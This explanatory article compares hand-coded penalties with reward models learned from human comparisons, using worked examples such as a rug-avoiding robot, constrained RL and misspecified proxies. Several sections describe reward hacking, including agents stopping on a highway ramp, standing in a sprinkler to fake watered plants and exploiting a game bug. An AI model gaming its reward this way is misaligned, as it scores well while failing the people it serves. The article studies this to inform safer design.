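# Hand-coded penalties as a stand-in for human preferences, compared with reward models learned from human comparisons

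## What are hand-coded penalties, reward models and simulated human feedback?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and a reward function gives it a number for that step. Over many attempts, training makes the actions that lead to high numbers more common. In the standard set-up, only the reward function carries information about the goal, so whoever writes it decides what counts as good behaviour.

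A delivery robot crossing a busy shopping mall chooses a speed and a direction at each step. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) sets out in full a common reward function for such robots. The robot receives 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 for an uneventful step. To discourage it from crowding people, the function also gives it −0.1 + d/2 when it comes within 0.2 metres of a person, where d is the distance between them in metres. The robot therefore loses 0.05 for each step spent 10 centimetres away, and nearly 0.1 for each step spent almost touching.

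The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over a whole run. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return. Suppose the robot squeezes through a group of people, spends three steps 10 centimetres from somebody and arrives at step 30. Its return is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. A detour that disturbs nobody but takes 60 steps has a higher return of 1. Many training schemes, however, give later rewards less weight. If each step of delay takes 1% off a reward, the return is about 0.61 for squeezing through (with the close passes halfway along) and about 0.55 for the detour. A robot trained on the discounted sum would therefore learn to push through the group without any malfunction in the program.

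The line about 0.2 metres is a hand-coded penalty, a fixed formula written by a programmer that subtracts reward for behaviour people presumably dislike. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of robots trained by reinforcement learning to move among people, reports a penalty for uncomfortable closeness in every work it covers. Each penalty also needs a weight, which sets how much it counts against everything else. In *EmoBipedNav* (2025), the designers of a two-legged robot subtracted 0.1 when it entered a pedestrian's discomfort zone. When they tried larger penalties, such as 0.6, the robot intruded less often but took longer to arrive. The designers, rather than pedestrians, chose between the two versions.

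Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward function to guide learning, and a penalty is one such term. A special form, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged, but an ordinary penalty is not guaranteed to do so. The penalty is also part of a proxy reward, which stands in for what people want and may differ from it. Wang and colleagues point out that distance is only one of the things that make a robot comfortable to be near. They mention robots that keep spinning through 180 degrees to avoid collisions, which the formula rewards but people find unnatural. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy reward while failing to do what people wanted.

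To hand-code a penalty, a programmer must be able to express in code what people dislike, and for many tasks nobody can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table. Most people can recognize a clean table, but few could define one in terms of the robot's sensor readings. Having a person score every step instead would take too much of their time, because agents of this kind train for hundreds or thousands of hours.

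Christiano and colleagues collected human comparisons. A person watched two segments, clips of the agent's behaviour lasting one or two seconds each, and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that she could not compare them. A reward model, here a set of neural networks, learned to predict these choices using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference in total reward between two segments into the probability that a person prefers one of them. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience, and the agent trained on rewards that the reward model supplied for all of it.

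Researchers use the term "reward model" in different ways. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) describes its contribution as a "reward model", but the contribution is a formula that was not trained on anyone's choices. The formula places a penalty around each pedestrian that is highest close to the body and fades across four zones of personal space. Soualhi and colleagues set the radius, spread and importance of each zone and multiplied the result by a weight of 15. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, follows a usage in which this is a reward function, a static part of the environment, whereas a reward model is learned from human preferences.

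A learned reward model is still a proxy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists trained reward models as proxy rewards, alongside rule-based checks and scores from a language model acting as judge. Although a reward model is learned from people, an agent can still exploit its errors.

### Three arrangements

The mall robot can get its manners in three ways.

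In arrangement A, the hand-coded penalty goes directly into the reward, with no comparisons or reward model. For example, when the robot passes somebody at 10 centimetres, the program subtracts 0.05 from the reward, and the agent learns from the result.

Arrangement B uses the formula only to compare segments of the robot's travel. A short program, called a scripted teacher, adds up the coded reward in each of two segments and picks the one with the higher total. A reward model trains on these choices, and the agent trains on the reward model, so the agent never receives the formula's own numbers. Christiano and colleagues ran this arrangement alongside their human experiments, with the benchmark's task reward as the formula. They called the program a "synthetic oracle", and it answered each request for a comparison immediately.

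In arrangement C, people make the comparisons. Wang and colleagues built it for their robot because they did not trust the distance formula. Their human teachers compared pairs of trajectory segments and marked one as better or the two as equal, and a reward model learned from these judgments. The teachers could respond to abruptness, hesitation or anything else they saw without having to name it first.

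| | Who supplies the judgment | When | What can still change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Penalty in the reward** | A programmer, through a formula and its weight | Before training | Nothing, unless the programmer stops the run and rewrites the formula |
| **B. Scripted teacher** | A programmer, through a formula that a program uses to answer comparisons | The formula before training, the answers during it | The reward model's errors about the formula, but not the formula |
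| **C. Human comparisons** | People who look at the agent's behaviour | During training, if people go on answering | The reward model's errors and the goal itself |

The last column matters most when the agent does something nobody planned for. Suppose the mall robot learns to clear a path by driving fast at people and stopping just over 20 centimetres away. Under arrangement A, the formula gives no penalty for this, so the habit stays. A scripted teacher that uses the same formula will also rate it as acceptable, and each further answer will reinforce that rating in the reward model. A person who sees the clip can mark it down the first time it appears.

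Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons while the agent trained kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) makes ongoing feedback part of its definition of the field. A human defines and refines the objective during training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning fixes it in advance. The advantage depends on people continuing to give feedback, so a team that gathers all its comparisons first and then freezes the reward model loses most of it.

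### One name for two procedures

Researchers use the term "simulated human feedback" for two things. One is a hand-coded penalty formula that imitates a person's reaction, such as discomfort at a robot's approach. The other is a program that takes a person's place in an experiment by comparing two segments and choosing one.

The abstract of *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Nazir and Banerjee, 2025) states that biased human feedback cut an agent's average reward by nearly 94%. The agent drove a simulated car on a four-lane highway, and no person judged its driving. The "human feedback" was a table of coefficients for lane changes, collision risk and speed, which the program added to the reward at each step. A balanced driver's table gave +1 for keeping to one lane, while an aggressive driver's table gave −2 for that and +2 for changing lanes twice. Nazir and Banerjee say openly that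 they use rules as a stand-in for people and that the practice is common. But someone who read only the abstract would attribute the 94% drop to feedback from real people rather than to bad hand-coded coefficients.

Their experiment also shows how much it can matter how a driving style is conveyed to the agent. In a second set of runs, a model first learned from the feedback and then conveyed the same driving styles to the agent.

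| Coded driving style | Average reward, rules added directly | Average reward, through a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 28.5 | 27.6 |
| Aggressive | 5.9 | 29.4 |
| Reckless | 1.8 | 25.4 |

With the reckless rules added directly, the average run lasted 3 of a possible 40 steps, compared with 34 through the learned model. Nazir and Banerjee credit the model's ability to generalise, which they think protects the agent from skewed feedback. Alternatively, the model may have learned the rules poorly and so weakened their effect, which helps when the rules are bad. Training was short (10,000 steps), and the model learned from feedback on recorded driving rather than pairwise comparisons, so the setup resembles arrangement B but isn't an instance of it. Still, testing only the directly added rules would have led to the wrong conclusion about their effect through a learned model.

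Arrangement B tests the whole process of learning from comparisons. Pairs of segments have to be selected for comparison, the reward model has to infer amounts of reward from choices alone, and the agent has to learn from a reward that shifts each time the model updates. Any of these steps can fail even if the formula is perfect. Arrangement A skips them all and gives the agent the formula's exact value at every step. An experiment of type A therefore cannot show whether learning from comparisons works, how many comparisons it takes or how wrong answers affect it. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey, which excludes reward shaping because there the human contribution only supplements an objective that somebody has already given.

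A reward model trained on simulated feedback can faithfully reproduce the formula that generated the feedback, but this doesn't establish whether people agree with the formula. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) includes tests with a scripted teacher only "for reference purposes" and warns against treating scripted and human teachers as interchangeable.

Research on language models has added a version of B in which the judge is a learned model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scores two responses to a prompt, converts the scores into a probability and uses it to choose one response at random. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar set-up that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023.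 A large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges, and researchers measure how far a policy trained on another reward model drifts from the gold model. These judges learned their standards instead of following a formula written by a programmer, so their answers reflect human preferences indirectly and include the judge model's errors in predicting them. This is still a version of B because, as with the scripted teacher, a program gives the answers and no person looks at what the agent is doing now.

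### Why researchers use a substitute

Researchers simulate human feedback first of all to save money and time. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task. Each comparison took three to five seconds, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours of work. That is manageable for one trained agent, but a research group that wants to try ten variants of a method on eight tasks, with five repeats of each, needs 400 such sessions. A scripted teacher can make these comparisons without anyone having to wait for a person.

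Human participants also make experiments hard to control. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021) notes that they differ in knowledge, accuracy and teaching style, get tired, and learn how the agent behaves, so the same person judges differently the second time. Recruiting new participants avoids that last problem but costs more. A simulated user starts every experiment from the same state, and researchers can set its error rate to test how errors affect the agent's learning.

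The reason most specific to this field is that researchers need a known right answer. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for learning from comparisons, explain that nobody has access to the reward function inside a person's head, if there is one, so researchers can't use it to score an agent trained on human comparisons. When a scripted teacher works from a coded task reward, researchers can hide that reward from the agent, train it on the teacher's comparisons and then measure how much of the reward it earned. Lee and colleagues report this as a fraction of what an agent earns when it trains on the task reward directly. They consider a teacher that never errs unrealistic, so they also built versions that make mistakes.

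These reasons apply mostly to arrangement B, which researchers use to test methods they hope to apply to people later. Arrangement A often has no later stage. In robot navigation, for example, the proximity penalties are meant to shape the robot's final behaviour. They are practical because the programmer can read the formula, it gives the same result every time, and it supplies a signal at every step without anyone having to watch.

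Either way, somebody has to know the answer beforehand. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* states that simulated users need an existing solution or body of knowledge to draw on, so they suit problems that researchers already understand. Christiano and colleagues also trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, using about an hour of human comparisons. They chose the task because it was unclear how to write a reward function for it, so they had no formula to give a scripted teacher.

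## How does a fixed penalty change what an agent learns?

A fixed penalty enters training through one line of arithmetic. At every step the program computes

new reward = task reward − w × cost

The programmer's code assigns each step a cost, for example 1 for a step onto a rug and 0 for any other step, and w is the penalty weight. The mall robot's distance rule has the same form, with a cost of 0.2 − d and a weight of one half. The agent receives only the resulting reward, so it treats a reward of −3 the same way whether the cause is a slow task or a dirty rug.

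An agent needs to consider more than the next reward, because an action with little or no immediate penalty can lead to a large one later. Many training methods therefore have it estimate the value of each action, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. After each step, the method moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the new situation. A penalty first lowers the estimated value of the action that incurs it. Over repeated runs, it also lowers the estimates for earlier actions, back to the point where the agent could have taken another path.

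For any given policy, the penalised value splits exactly into two parts, as Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, show:

penalised value = task value − w × expected total cost

The penalty weight w sets how much task reward the agent will give up to reduce the penalized quantity by one unit. Raising w changes the agent's choice only when some alternative reduces that quantity enough that the reduction, multiplied by w, exceeds the task reward lost by switching.

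### The robot and the rug

A household robot earns 10 for reaching its goal and loses 1 per step. The direct route takes 4 steps, and the first two land on a rug. A detour takes 8 steps and avoids the rug. The robot can also refuse the job, which returns 0. To keep the sums simple, later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

The values on the direct route are easiest to work out backwards from the goal. One step from the goal, the value is 10 − 1 = 9. On the second rug cell, two steps from the goal, it is 8. Moving from the first rug cell to the second incurs the step penalty of 1 and the rug penalty w, so the value on the first rug cell is 8 − 1 − w = 7 − w. Moving from the start to the first rug cell incurs the same penalties, so the value at the start is 6 − 2w. The way round is worth 10 − 8 = 2 at any weight.

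| Weight w | Direct route | Way round | Refusing | Robot's choice | Choice if furniture blocks the way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | Direct | Direct |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Direct | Direct |
| 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Way round | Direct |
| 4 | −2 | 2 | 0 | Way round | Refuses |

When the penalty w is between 0 and 2, it lowers the robot's return but doesn't change its route. Above 2, the robot goes round the rug whenever it can. If furniture blocks the way round, the robot crosses the rug when w is below 3 and doesn't do the job when w is above 3. If a person wants the robot to avoid the rug where possible but still do the job, their preferences imply a w between 2 and 3, even if they don't know it. A programmer who picks 1 because it is a round number gets a robot that crosses the rug every day. Picking 5 to be safe produces a robot that doesn't do the job when the way round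 is blocked.

The right range for w also depends on the room. Suppose the direct route in the next room crosses only one rug cell, and everything else is the same. The direct route now returns 6 − w, so the robot goes round when w exceeds 4 and refuses a blocked job when w exceeds 6. The owner's wishes haven't changed, but the right weight is now between 4 and 6, and no single weight works in both rooms. Her rule is "go round if you can, cross if you must", and a penalty per cell can only match it for one layout at a time. The range also depends on the task reward. If the programmer raises the reward at the goal from 10 to 20, the robot in the first room still starts going round at 2, but it doesn't refuse a blocked job until w passes 8.

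The same problem occurs in larger tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments to find the largest weight agents could be given before their return fell to 75% or less of its unpenalised level. That weight was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

Developers also use a fixed penalty to make language models less wordy when they write out their reasoning before answering. They subtract a length penalty from the reward for a correct answer. *PACE* (Feng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the program subtracts a weight multiplied by the answer's length, scaled from 0 for the shortest attempt to 1 for the longest. If the weight is above 1, the shortest wrong answer scores better than the longest correct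 one, so the model, like the robot that refuses the job, does best by giving up quickly on a hard problem.

Feng and colleagues found that a uniform length penalty left accuracy high on easy mathematics problems but sharply reduced it on hard ones, which need more steps. They replaced the single weight with one that shrinks towards zero as the model's success rate on a problem falls. The resulting model used 55.7% fewer tokens (the word fragments in which such models write) than the original, and its average accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.5%. A model trained with a uniform penalty used 39.7% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell to 65.2%. Their method also protected the opening steps of each answer during early training, so the variable weight may not explain all of the improvement.

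When training begins, the robot has not yet tried any of these routes. It knows nothing about the goal and is likely to reach the rug first. With w at 2.5, each step onto the rug lowers its total reward by 3.5. Until it finds the goal, refusing the job scores higher than anything else it has tried, and it may settle on refusing even though going round the rug would earn 2. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe this difficulty in general terms in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, too large a one may keep the agent from learning anything, and a designer cannot calculate before training which weight will give the level of safety she wants.

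### Potential-based shaping

A reward added only to speed up learning can also change the best policy. In lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per step and earns 100 at its goal. If the programmer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, the bicycle earns more by riding in circles than by reaching the goal.

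The slides present a paper of the same title, in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that one kind of added reward never has this effect. The programmer first assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, the program adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor, γ, is the number by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. It was 0.99 in the earlier example where a step of delay reduced a reward by 1%. According to the theorem, a policy is best with F added exactly when it is best without it.

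The proof adds up the shaping rewards over a whole run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, with each one discounted for its delay:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The terms for s₂ cancel in the same way, and so do all the others except the two at the ends. The total is

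γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the result is the same. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so F shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Klassen gives a second version of the argument, using action values. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action available in state s, and subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change which is best. This holds for any policy, so policies that are nearly best also stay nearly best.

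Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the standard exception for rescaling all rewards by a positive factor or shifting them by a constant. It also corrects a common misreading of the theorem by noting that a single step around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, though the agent can't raise its total return by repeating the loop.

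### A refunded rug penalty

On the robot's direct route, a potential of 0 on bare floor, −w on the first rug cell and −2w on the second reproduces the rug penalty exactly for the first two steps, but the two rewards differ when the robot steps off the rug.

| Step on the direct route | Task reward | Fixed penalty | Potential-based penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onto the first rug cell | −1 | −w | −w |
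| Onto the second rug cell | −1 | −w | −w |
| Off the rug | −1 | 0 | +2w |
| To the goal | −1 + 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **−2w** | **0** |

The robot gets the whole penalty back when it leaves the rug, so the direct route is worth 6 and the way round is worth 2, whether w is 1 or 1,000. The robot therefore crosses the rug every time.

A refunded penalty can still affect learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates include the potential. A robot with the refunded penalty therefore starts as if it had a low estimate of the rug's value, then corrects that estimate as it learns how much reward it gets for crossing.

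That starting point can help or do harm. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid with a line of lava and a single gap in it. One potential was based on straight-line distance to the goal and rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. The theorem requires the potential to be zero at the end of any run, including one that ends in lava. An agent halfway to the goal therefore received about +0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most about +0.12 for a step towards the goal. Dying never became the best policy, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether a run ends in lava or at the goal. But early in training, agents with this potential died in the lava more than twice as often as agents without shaping. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning on the same grid. A negative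 potential near the lava would not change the best policy or make the agent safe, even though it looks like a safety penalty.

A programmer adds a rug penalty because she believes the task reward leaves something out. Under the task reward alone, the best policy crosses the rug, and the penalty fails unless it changes that. A penalty meant to express a preference therefore can't be potential-based, because potential-based penalties never change the best policy. The theorem's guarantee applies to a task reward that is already right, so it doesn't cover a penalty meant to correct one. Without that guarantee, the programmer can't be sure in advance that the new best policy is the one she wanted.

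### Setting a limit instead of a weight

In constrained reinforcement learning, the programmer still writes a cost function but also sets a limit d on the expected total cost, and training looks for the policy with the highest return within that limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments for such methods, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. With a fixed fine, the car may earn more by driving recklessly if the trips are lucrative enough. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training method raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

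A common way to do this keeps the penalty formula and adjusts its weight, known here as a Lagrange multiplier, as training goes on:

new w = old w + η × (measured cost − d), and never less than 0

The step size η controls how fast the weight changes. The weight rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent stays below it.

Suppose the rug's owner allows half a rug cell per job on average, the step size is 0.6, and the robot finds the best route for each new weight before the next adjustment. At a weight of 0, the robot crosses two cells, which is 1.5 over the limit, so the weight rises by 0.9. It crosses again at 0.9 and at 1.8, and the weight reaches 2.7. The robot then goes round the rug, which puts it 0.5 under the limit, so the weight falls by 0.3 per job, to 2.4, 2.1 and then 1.8, where the robot crosses again. From then on it crosses the rug in one job out of four,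 which averages exactly half a cell per job.

No fixed weight reliably produces this result. The robot always crosses if the weight is below 2 and never crosses if it is above 2. At exactly 2, crossing and going round earn the same, so the reward doesn't favour crossing in one job out of four over crossing in all or none. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a task with three locations, where an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two and as much as possible in the third. No fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent learns to do this, although choosing at random between the two moves available at each location would work. Adjusting the weight during training produces behaviour that meets the requirements over time, but the policy at any one moment may not meet them.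 If the rug robot's training stops when the weight is 2.4, it will never cross again, and if training stops at 1.8, it will cross on every job. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the weight after training and include its current value in what the agent observes.

This abrupt switching has led researchers to look for smoother rules. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) adjusts the weight with a standard controller, much as an engineer might control a heater's power, with the cost limit as the target instead of a temperature. The controller also responds to how fast the cost is changing. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a given policy, the exact solution for the weight jumps from one extreme to the other as the cost crosses the limit. It adds a term that makes the weight respond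 continuously.

### How adjusted weights perform

Tessler and colleagues compared fixed and adjusted weights on six simulated robots. Each robot earned reward mainly for moving forward. The limit on average motor force, or torque, was 25%, which was meant to prolong the life of the motors. The table gives the results for a fixed weight of 0.1 and for the adjusted weight.

| Robot | Torque, fixed weight | Reward, fixed weight | Torque, adjusted weight | Reward, adjusted weight |
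|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8% | 16.5 | 24% | 72.7 |
| Walker | 13.6% | 823.5 | 25.2% | 591.6 |
| Hopper | 15.7% | 865.9 | 26% | 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.5% | 1,151.8 | 24.3% | 606.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 13.9% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6% | 1,012.2 | 15.2% | 1,031.5 |

The same fixed weight left two robots above the limit and left the half-cheetah with no reward. The adjusted weight brought every robot close to the limit or below it, though three ended slightly above. The walker, however, earned more reward and used much less torque with the fixed weight.

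Limits also have support outside robotics. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried landed within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adjusted weight, 15 did. They concede that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked. But a badly chosen weight changes the problem being solved, while a badly chosen step size usually just slows down the solution. A limit is also easier for outsiders to check. Anyone can check whether a robot stayed under half a rug cell per job, but lowering a weight from 2.5 to 1.9 may look like routine tuning, even though the robot will now cross the rug every time.

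Keeping to a limit can greatly reduce an agent's return. Ray and colleagues tested one method with an adjusted penalty weight across 18 simulated navigation environments. It reduced violations of the limit to under 3% of an unconstrained agent's level, but also reduced return to 24%.

### What the programmer still decides

With a limit, the programmer chooses the limit instead of guessing the weight. If she sets it at zero rug cells, the robot goes round the rug once the weight passes 2, and the weight soon stops rising. If furniture then blocks the way round, the robot can't do the job without exceeding the limit, so the weight climbs past 3 and the robot stops doing the job. A limit of zero therefore doesn't work for the owner, who wants the job done anyway.

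An average limit can make the robot do what the owner wants if the programmer knows how often the way round is blocked. The programmer therefore has to guess that frequency instead of the size of the penalty. Suppose the way round is blocked in one job out of ten. If the robot crosses only in those jobs, it uses two cells every ten jobs, or 0.2 per job. With a limit of 0.2, the weight can settle between 2 and 3, and the robot behaves as the owner wants. If blocked routes later become twice as common, the same limit forces the robot to refuse about half of those jobs.

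The choice of limit can matter more than the method for enforcing it. In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained language models to keep their reasoning near a target length, using a length penalty with either a constant or an adjusted weight. With a target of 4,000 tokens, the smaller model's average score on four sets of competition mathematics problems went from 33.1% before this training to 33.9% with the adjusted weight and 31.5% with the constant one. With a target of 8,000 tokens, a larger model dropped more than five points with either weight, from 75.5% to 70.1% with the adjusted one and 69.9% with the constant one. The researchers chose the target themselves, and they also had to decide how to reward answers shorter than the target. The textbook formula would have given those answers a bonus, which the researchers removed because it could have taught the models to answer too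 briefly.

The programmer first has to decide whether she is dealing with a requirement or a preference. Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits for requirements that nobody may trade away. They accept that a penalty may suit something people would merely like less of, because a limit would set a sharp cutoff where none exists. The rug's owner is somewhere in between, since she would accept some wear on the rug, but not just to save four steps.

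Finally, either approach needs a cost function, and adjusting the weight doesn't correct a bad one. If the code counts rug cells and the owner cares about mud, the robot can stay within its limit while it tracks mud across the bare floor. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints don't remove the problem of specifying what people want, but only move it from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that a cost function doesn't have to be hand-coded, since the techniques for learning rewards from human data can also be used to learn costs.

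## How do hand-coded penalties go wrong?

A programmer who writes a penalty can leave an unwanted effect out of the formula, measure it by the wrong quantity or give it the wrong weight.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tests faults like these in four simulated tasks: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, the researchers chose a formula as the true goal and wrote one or more faulty versions as proxy rewards, nine in all. They trained agents on the proxies and scored their behaviour with the true formula. With five of the nine proxies, the true score fell as the agents became more capable. Because the true goal is also a formula, such experiments measure how far one formula departs from another. The researchers still have to judge whether the true formula matches what people want.

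### A cost left out

In the pandemic task, the agent decides each day whether to raise, lower or maintain restrictions on a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. The proxy omits the political cost of restrictions, which the true formula includes. Agents with larger neural networks learned to impose strict rules early, before intensive-care wards filled up. This kept both illness and average restrictions low, and so earned a high proxy reward. But people in the city would have lived under strict rules while seeing few signs of disease, and Pan and colleagues point out that this may provoke unrest.

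An omission like this is easy to repair once somebody notices it. The programmer adds a term that penalizes strict rules when infection is low, and health officials who have never trained an agent can read that line and argue about it. A neural network trained on people's choices lacks this advantage because it has no such line to read. But reading the formula is less helpful for finding the omission, because the formula contains only what the programmer thought of.

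Researchers have therefore tried to write one general penalty for damage that nobody thought to list. A common test is a small grid in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a version in which pushing the box into a corner is irreversible and carries a penalty that the agent can't see. One proposal, relative reachability, subtracts reward for states that the agent can no longer reach but could have reached if it had done nothing, such as every arrangement with the box out of the corner. Another, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals, often random ones, and subtracts reward when an action changes how well it could pursue them. Both formulas penalize breaking a vase more than moving it, as people would want, without a list of fragile objects. But neither separates the permanent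 changes people mind from those they don't, and breaking an egg for an omelette is as irreversible as breaking a vase. They also miss harm that doesn't affect what the agent can do later, such as the mall robot frightening a pedestrian by driving too close.

### A cost measured by the wrong quantity

In the traffic task, self-driving cars join a highway full of simulated human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is the mean speed of all the cars. In ordinary traffic, journeys are usually shorter when the mean speed is higher. But suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and letting one more car in would slow all 21 to 27. If the joining car instead stops on the ramp for good, the mean speed is 600/21, or about 28.6. Stopping therefore earns a higher reward, although the people in that car never arrive. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, agents with small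 networks learned to merge, while agents with large networks learned to stop on the ramp.

Measuring the right quantity over too small an area causes similar problems. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways can improve its figures by pushing congestion onto local streets. When Pan and colleagues used a proxy that measured speed only near the merge, the true reward also fell.

A penalty based on a sensor reading can go wrong if the agent can change the reading without changing the thing it measures. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a small example of this problem, in which an agent is supposed to water tomato plants but its reward depends on how many appear watered. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a version with a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered when the agent stands in it, so the agent can collect its reward while the plants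 dry out. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisited the tomato-watering example with language-model agents.

In the insulin task, the true goal depends on whose wishes count. Laidlaw and colleagues made the patient's health the true goal and used a proxy that puts the cost of treatment first. The agent sets a dose every five minutes, so doses only slightly below normal add up, and the patient's glucose ends far outside the healthy range. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) sets up the task the same way. But Pan and colleagues had earlier used the same two formulas in opposite roles, with a medical measure of risk as the proxy and low cost as the true goal, on behalf of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. With insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, they found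 that the larger network's treatment lowered the patient's risk but cost more overall. Either goal could be right for some patient, but no patient chose between them in these experiments.

### A wrong weight

Pan and colleagues tested a traffic proxy that penalized lane changes too lightly, and the true reward dropped sharply as the networks grew. Three other proxies with wrong weights caused no such drop. They gave too little weight to acceleration in traffic, health in a pandemic simulation and smooth movement in the video game Riverraid.

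As with the rug robot, a wrong weight does harm only if it changes which behaviour scores highest. Nine hand-picked proxies are too few to establish how often this happens, and an error that is harmless early in training may do harm later. In Riverraid, agents trained with too small a penalty for jerky movement improved on both the proxy and true rewards at first. With further training, their proxy reward kept rising while their true reward fell.

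### More capable agents

Pan and colleagues mainly studied how an agent's capability affects the damage. They varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. True reward was also lower when the cars could control their acceleration more finely, and slightly lower when more testing gave the pandemic agent better information.

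If agents suddenly switch behavior as they become more capable, a safety test on a weaker agent can give false reassurance. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. Each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

More capable agents don't always do worse under a faulty reward formula. In the game Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true goal was a high game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without flying.

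These results date from 2022, and the networks were tiny by today's standards; one of the trusted agents had a single layer of four units. Laidlaw and colleagues later measured the damage in several of the same environments. In the table, "ordinary behaviour" means a reasonable starting policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. All scores use the true formula, and higher is better.

| Task | Ordinary behaviour | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy but kept near ordinary behaviour | Trained on the true formula |
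|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

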